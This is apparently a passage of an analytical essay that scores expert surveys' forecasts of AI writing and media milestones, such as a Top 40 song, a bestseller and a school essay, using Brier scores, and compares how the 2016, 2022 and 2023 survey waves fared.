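The last of the ten-year forecasts in the fixed-years framing came due on 28 June 2026. The median answers come from AI Impacts.

| Item | Median chance | Score if reached | Score if not reached | Strict outcome | Lenient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 27.5% | 0.53 | 0.08 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Artist imitation | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | Not reached | Not reached |
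| Voice actor | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Not reached | Reached |
| New viewpoint | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Not reached | Reached |
| Bestseller | 1% | 0.98 | 0.00 | Not reached | Not reached |
| School essay | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | Reached | Reached |

The six scores average 0.25 under both the strict and lenient readings, the same score as predicting 50% for every milestone. The readings differ only on the voice actor and the new viewpoint. The median answer for both was 50%, so the score is the same whether or not the milestone was reached. The probabilities add up to 2.1 expected milestones, compared with one reached under the strict reading and three under the lenient reading.

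These respondents lost the most points on the essay, because they gave AI only a 25% chance of writing it by 2026 and it could do so by early 2023. They lost fewer points on artist imitation, even though they gave it the highest chance of the six milestones. Their score benefited most from their being almost certain that AI would not write a bestseller.

Changing the verdict on a milestone changes its score by 1 − 2p, where p is the stated probability. For the Top 40 song the difference is 0.45, and the lenient date missed the deadline by only about five weeks. Artist imitation could also go the other way for someone who gives more weight to recent progress. The average then depends on both verdicts:

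| Reached by mid-2026? | Artist imitation not reached | Artist imitation reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 not reached | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Top 40 reached | 0.32 | 0.29 |

There is a reasonable case for the second row. Levermore gave laboratories a year after the forecast date to show a result. By that rule, nobody should score the ten-year forecasts until mid-2027, and the Top 40 milestone has already been met under the lenient reading. The respondents would then have done clearly worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

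Using means instead of medians makes the score depend less on whether the Top 40 song counts as reached. For the four items with published means, the score is 0.22 either way under the lenient reading. If the song counts as reached, the score is 0.33 with medians and 0.26 with means, because the mean chance for that item was 42%.

The people who named years did better, averaging 0.19 under either reading. They put the 50% point for the Top 40, artist-imitation, voice-actor and new-viewpoint milestones at exactly ten years, which scores 0.25 on each whatever the outcome, so changing the verdict on the two songs would not affect their average. They gave the bestseller a 10% chance within ten years, and a straight line between their answers for the essay gives about 65%. The survey's predictions therefore beat a constant 50% in one framing and only equal it in the other, and most of the difference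 comes from the essay.

### Skill or luck?

In their paper, Grace and colleagues suggested checking the predictions against outcomes, since many of the milestones were expected within a decade. They thought the forecasts might have some accuracy because progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods, and because combining many people's forecasts usually gives a better forecast than a random individual's. But they also cited a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

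Six milestones are too few to show whether the forecasts reflected skill, even if the outcomes were unrelated. Suppose a skilled forecaster gives each of six milestones either a 70% or a 30% chance, and the outcome she considers more likely happens 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. She will still do worse than the constant forecast about 26% of the time, because she will be wrong on three or more milestones. Someone who chooses between 70% and 30% by tossing a coin will do better than the constant forecast about 34% of the time.

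The outcomes were also closely related. Language models made good essays possible, and similar models trained on compressed audio now produce songs and voices. A respondent's accuracy on several milestones would therefore have depended largely on guessing when such models would become good. The new-viewpoint milestone was the most independent of the six, because its early progress came from radiance fields, and it also has the largest error under the lenient reading. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the six milestones provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

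Levermore found a similar pattern across the full list. AI had advanced faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. All three robotics milestones were still unmet, as were six of the seven that required playing games well. Because the errors cluster by field, the 32 milestones amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests.

Alexander suspected that the 2016 respondents had been lucky. He argued that, no matter what year they are asked, people predict about three years for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for those that sound moderately hard, and about fifty for those that sound very hard. This habit produces good forecasts only if progress happens to keep to that schedule. Respondents in 2022 gave similar waiting times and did much worse, which strongly supports his suspicion.

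One way to test this is to compare the respondent medians with a forecast of ten years for every milestone. Four of the six medians were ten years, so only the other two, seven years for the essay and thirty for the bestseller, can show judgement about individual tasks. Both differ from ten in the right direction, since the essay came first and the bestseller is one of two milestones not shown to have been met under the lenient reading. Someone who picked one milestone at random as the earliest and another as the latest would do as well one time in fifteen.

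The rest of the survey weakens what would otherwise be modest evidence of skill. Respondents who gave probabilities thought the essay less likely by 2026 than every other item except the bestseller. The aggregate medians, which combine both groups, order the items only a little better than chance. Under the lenient reading, they put nine of the 14 pairs that can be compared in the right order, while guessing would average seven.

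The bestseller is the only one of the six milestones that both groups predicted correctly, and it was probably the easiest to judge. Software in 2016 could not write a coherent page, so a novel was bound to seem many years away.

The other 26 milestones provide more independent evidence because they depend much less on generative models. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years, and those not yet reached in 2023 included assembling any LEGO set, beating professional testers at every Atari game and folding laundry as well as a shop employee. Rescoring the whole list would therefore reveal more about the respondents' skill than further argument about the two songs.

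## Did later surveys predict better?

The 2022 survey did worse than the 2016 survey on the milestones that AI has probably reached. Under the lenient reading, its respondent medians were too late by an average of 2.8 years, compared with an average error of 1.0 year in 2016, even though the 2022 respondents were six years closer to the events. Under the strict reading, the comparison is inconclusive because most of the 2022 dates are still in the future. The 2023 respondents expected an AI bestseller much sooner, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

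### The new dates

The table lists the two kinds of median separately because switching between them can look like a change of opinion. The 2022 dates come from Alexander, who gives whole years.

| Item | 2016 respondent median | 2022 respondent median | 2016 aggregate median | 2023 aggregate median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | 2027 | Before 2030 |
| Artist imitation | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | By 2028 |
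| Voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | 2025 | By 2033 |
| New viewpoint | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | By 2033 |
| Bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | 2049 | Before 2030 |
| School essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | By 2033 |

The dates in the 2023 column are upper limits. Grace and colleagues report at least a 50% chance of artist imitation by 2028. None of the six items is on their list of tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, which puts all six at 2033 or earlier. The tighter limit for the hit song and the bestseller is less certain because it comes from a news summary, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

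The table leaves out the 2019 survey because Zhang and colleagues combined answers by a different method, so their dates can't be compared with those from the other surveys.

Portfolio reports a date for human-level AI from the December 2024 wave, but none for the six items. The human-level AI date is relevant to the theory about respondents' habits discussed below.

Even two aggregate medians are not always comparable. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. Grace and colleagues report that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date for human-level AI from 2059 to 2060, so a one-year shift between surveys means little by itself.

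### How the 2022 dates turned out

The survey ran in the summer of 2022, so the table counts from July 2022. The table covers the four milestones that have a lenient date.

| Item | Lenient date | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error in 2022 | Error in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essay | February 2023 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 years too late | 0.3 too late |
| New viewpoint | August 2023 | 5 | 1.1 | 3.9 years too late | 2.8 too late |
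| Voice actor | August 2025 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 years too late | 0.8 too late |
| Top 40 | August 2026 | 7 | 4.1 | 2.9 years too late | 0.3 too early |

On average, respondents expected these milestones to take 5.0 years, but they took 2.2. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" once it could be achieved within a year of work, so the error was even larger. For example, Bing's chatbot appeared about seven months after the survey, so a good school essay was probably already feasible when respondents predicted it was three years away.

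Under the strict reading, only the essay has an achievement date, and the 2022 forecast for it was 2.3 years too late. The 2022 forecast dates for the other five items have not arrived. If nobody publicly demonstrates artist imitation, the voice actor or the new viewpoint by mid-2027, those three forecasts will have been too early. They will still have been closer than the 2016 forecasts, which were for 2026, so the later survey could prove more accurate under this reading.

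The 2022 respondents put the six items in roughly the right order. They expected the essay first, then the voice actor, the new viewpoint and artist imitation all at the same time, then the Top 40 song, then the bestseller. Of the 14 pairs that can be ranked under the lenient verdicts, they ordered ten correctly and one incorrectly, and gave both items the same date in the other three. Randomly shuffling their six dates among the items would do as well about one time in 20. Part of the ordering was easy to get right, because language models could already write passable paragraphs in 2022, so the essay was an obvious choice for first place.

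### Nine early, none late

Alexander graded all 32 milestones in the 2022 survey against outcomes as of mid-2023. By his count, AI had reached nine of them, all earlier than the median respondent expected. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached that soon.

AI had already reached some of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey. The poker program Pluribus beat professional players in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion, and Alexander's judges counted that milestone as met, but the 2022 respondents expected it in 2027. By 2021, AI had also learned to sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes and to write simple Python programs, but respondents expected both in 2025. The survey team had kept these questions so that the results would be comparable with 2016. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, writes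 that the new survey was as close to the old one as practical.

In the judges' view, ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed: sorting long lists of numbers, answering factual questions with a definite answer, answering open-ended factual questions, giving good answers to questions with no agreed answer, and explaining the moves of a game-playing program. Respondents had expected each to take between four and ten years. The ninth milestone is the school essay, which Alexander dates to 2023.

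The nine-to-none split is less damning than it sounds, because no forecast could yet have proved too early when they were graded in 2023. The earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds. Grading of the 2016 survey had the same problem, but to a lesser degree. Some of the dates have since passed, including those for Angry Birds and StarCraft, so a new grading might find forecasts that were too early.

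The five ChatGPT milestones are also closer to one surprise than five, because a respondent who didn't foresee a general chatbot of that quality would have missed all of them.

The predictions were still poor. Respondents expected software to need several more years for things it could already do, and they were no more accurate about things it was about to do. Alexander also calculated the correlation between the order in which respondents expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them, which was only 0.1 to 0.2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). So respondents predicted the order of the six writing and media items well, but not the order of the whole list.

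### A date or a distance?

If Alexander is right that people name the same waiting times whatever the year, their forecasts mostly express an attitude, roughly "this is difficult but not impossible, and I support the people working on it". He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away.

The two surveys were six years apart. If respondents always predict that a milestone is the same number of years away, every predicted date should move six years later. If they have a particular date in mind and learn nothing new, that date should not change. The median shift across the 32 milestones was three years, so Alexander places respondents about halfway between these two patterns.

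The six items fit the hypothesis much less well.

| Item | Wait named in 2016 | Wait named in 2022 | Date if the wait had not changed | Date named in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 10 years | 7 years | 2032 | 2029 |
| Artist imitation | 10 years | 5 years | 2032 | 2027 |
| Voice actor | 10 years | 5 years | 2032 | 2027 |
| New viewpoint | 10 years | 5 years | 2032 | 2027 |
| Bestseller | 30 years | 10 years | 2052 | 2032 |
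| School essay | 7 years | 3 years | 2029 | 2025 |

Between surveys, the predicted wait for every item shortened by at least three years. The median shift in the predicted dates was one year.

A small shift like that doesn't even require an explanation from psychology. Someone who learns only that a milestone has not arrived should move their date later, because the early part of their probability curve is now ruled out. If F(t) is the chance they originally gave the milestone of arriving within t years, and s years have passed without it, the new 50% point is the t at which

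F(t) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

The median 2016 answers for artist imitation were 5, 10 and 20 years. The curve fitted to them earlier gives an 18% chance of success within six years. Assuming no success in that time, the new 50% point is where the original curve reaches 59%, which is 11.5 years after the survey, or late 2027. Respondents in 2022 also said 2027.

Respondents in 2016 gave the same answers for the new viewpoint and the Top 40 song. In 2022, the date was again 2027 for the viewpoint, and it was 2029 for the song. Researchers seem to have become slightly more pessimistic about the song than the passage of time alone would justify. They became more optimistic about the essay. Based on a curve through the 2016 answers of 2, 7 and 15 years, the passage of time would have moved the essay's date from 2023 to about the second half of 2026, but respondents said 2025.

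Part of the three-year shift across the full list also comes from the passage of time. Nine of the 2016 medians were for 2022 or earlier. By the time of the new survey, anyone who thought those milestones were still unmet had to name a later date, regardless of any forecasting habit. Without those nine, the median shift in Alexander's table drops from three years to one.

The results are still consistent with a looser version of his idea, in which the customary distance shrank from ten years to five as the field became more confident. In 2016, the median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. In 2022, it was exactly five years for 16 of them, including learning to win at poker, folding laundry, assembling Lego and imitating Taylor Swift. Eight of the 15 milestones that were ten years away in 2016 were exactly five years away in 2022. That change moves the predicted date from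 2026 to 2027, as happened with three of the six items. The medians alone are not enough to tell whether those respondents updated sensibly or swapped one round number for another.

The bestseller is the clearest exception to the pattern of forecasts staying a fixed number of years away, since its predicted date moved 14 years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But the 2022 answer is within the wide confidence interval around the 2016 median, so opinion could have shifted by much less than that.

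Forecasts of human-level AI also contradict the idea that respondents always give the same wait. Grace reports that the wait for a 50% chance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, a drop of eight years over a six-year period. Portfolio gives 2047 as the date in the 2023 wave and 2042 in the 2024 wave, whereas a constant 45-year wait would have given 2069 in 2024. The 2024 wait was 18 years, 27 years shorter than in the first survey about eight and a half years earlier.

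### What changed after ChatGPT

The 2023 survey went out in October, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the aggregate predicted date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11. On average, the dates moved 1.0 year earlier. If each task had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

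The size of the average change is better evidence. Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.0 years between tasks and a standard error of 0.18. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks, the usual formula, gives 0.35, about twice as much. Even with the larger figure, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 years earlier, so the shift is probably real. But both calculations treat the tasks as independent, and one striking product could have changed people's minds about many of them at once.

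A one-year change is modest after such a surprise, especially when the aggregate date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in the same period. Nearby dates have less room to move earlier, which explains part of the difference, but the predicted dates for 11 tasks moved later.

Only two of the six writing and media forecasts changed significantly at the 5% level in the reported tests. The forecast date moved about six years earlier for the bestseller (p = 0.004) and about two years earlier for the new viewpoint (p = 0.04). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if opinion had not changed. The six-year change can't be calculated from the table of dates above, because its 2022 column gives respondent medians and its 2023 column gives aggregate medians.

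If nothing has changed, six independent tests at the 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one result that looks significant by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

| Tests counted | Corrected threshold | Bestseller (p = 0.004) | New viewpoint (p = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six items | 0.0083 | Significant | Not significant |
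| All 32 original tasks | 0.0016 | Not significant | Not significant |

The correction for 32 tasks is probably too strict for the bestseller, because other evidence also shows forecasts moving earlier. The respondent median had already fallen by 14 years between 2016 and 2022. If Gizmodo's summary is right, the aggregate median went from 2049 in the first survey to before 2030 in the third. Researchers very likely came to expect an AI bestseller much sooner. The evidence for the new viewpoint is too weak to support the same conclusion.

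By October 2023, the lenient dates for the essay and the new viewpoint had already passed. But the method that Grace and colleagues used cannot produce the answer "already feasible". Every gamma curve starts at a probability of zero on the day of the survey, so the combined curve does too, and its 50% point always falls after the survey. For a task that AI can already do, the aggregate median is therefore always too late, even if most respondents know that AI can do it.

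### Why the 2022 answers were late

One explanation is that many respondents didn't know what AI could already do. People at a machine learning conference work on theory, robotics, medical images and many other areas, and few of them follow progress in poker or synthetic speech. Alexander notes that many may never have thought about these questions before the survey. The answers on poker and simple Python programs fit this explanation well, since those results had been public for a year or more.

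Respondents may instead have noticed that a milestone looked finished and concluded that the question must mean something harder, since a survey about the future would not normally ask about the past. Alexander tests this explanation with the five ChatGPT milestones. AI had not yet publicly met those, so nobody could have thought they were trick questions, but respondents still predicted waits of four to ten years.

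His test does not rule out that respondents read the wording more strictly than the judges did. A careful reader might think "good answers" must be reliably good, and ChatGPT in late 2022 often stated falsehoods with confidence. Under the strict reading of the six items, only the essay was reached by December 2026, so a 2022 respondent who used that standard and answered 2027 for the voice actor was not obviously too pessimistic. Strictness could plausibly explain late dates for items that require an expert listener or a particular artist. It is a less convincing explanation for the essay, where the strict and lenient dates are a month apart.

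A changed sample seems the weakest explanation. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had taken part in 2016, but both surveys drew on authors from the same two conferences, and the 2022 response rate was similar, at 17%. Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues in the 2023 survey had no notable effect on opinion. A different mix of countries could move an average, since people in the 2023 survey who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the rest. But that would not explain why so many people predicted that a task AI had already done was still several years away.

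Respondents' unfamiliarity with the subject and their use of round numbers explain most of the pattern. Someone who doesn't follow speech synthesis and has only a few seconds to answer will say "five years", and half of the 2022 medians were exactly five years.
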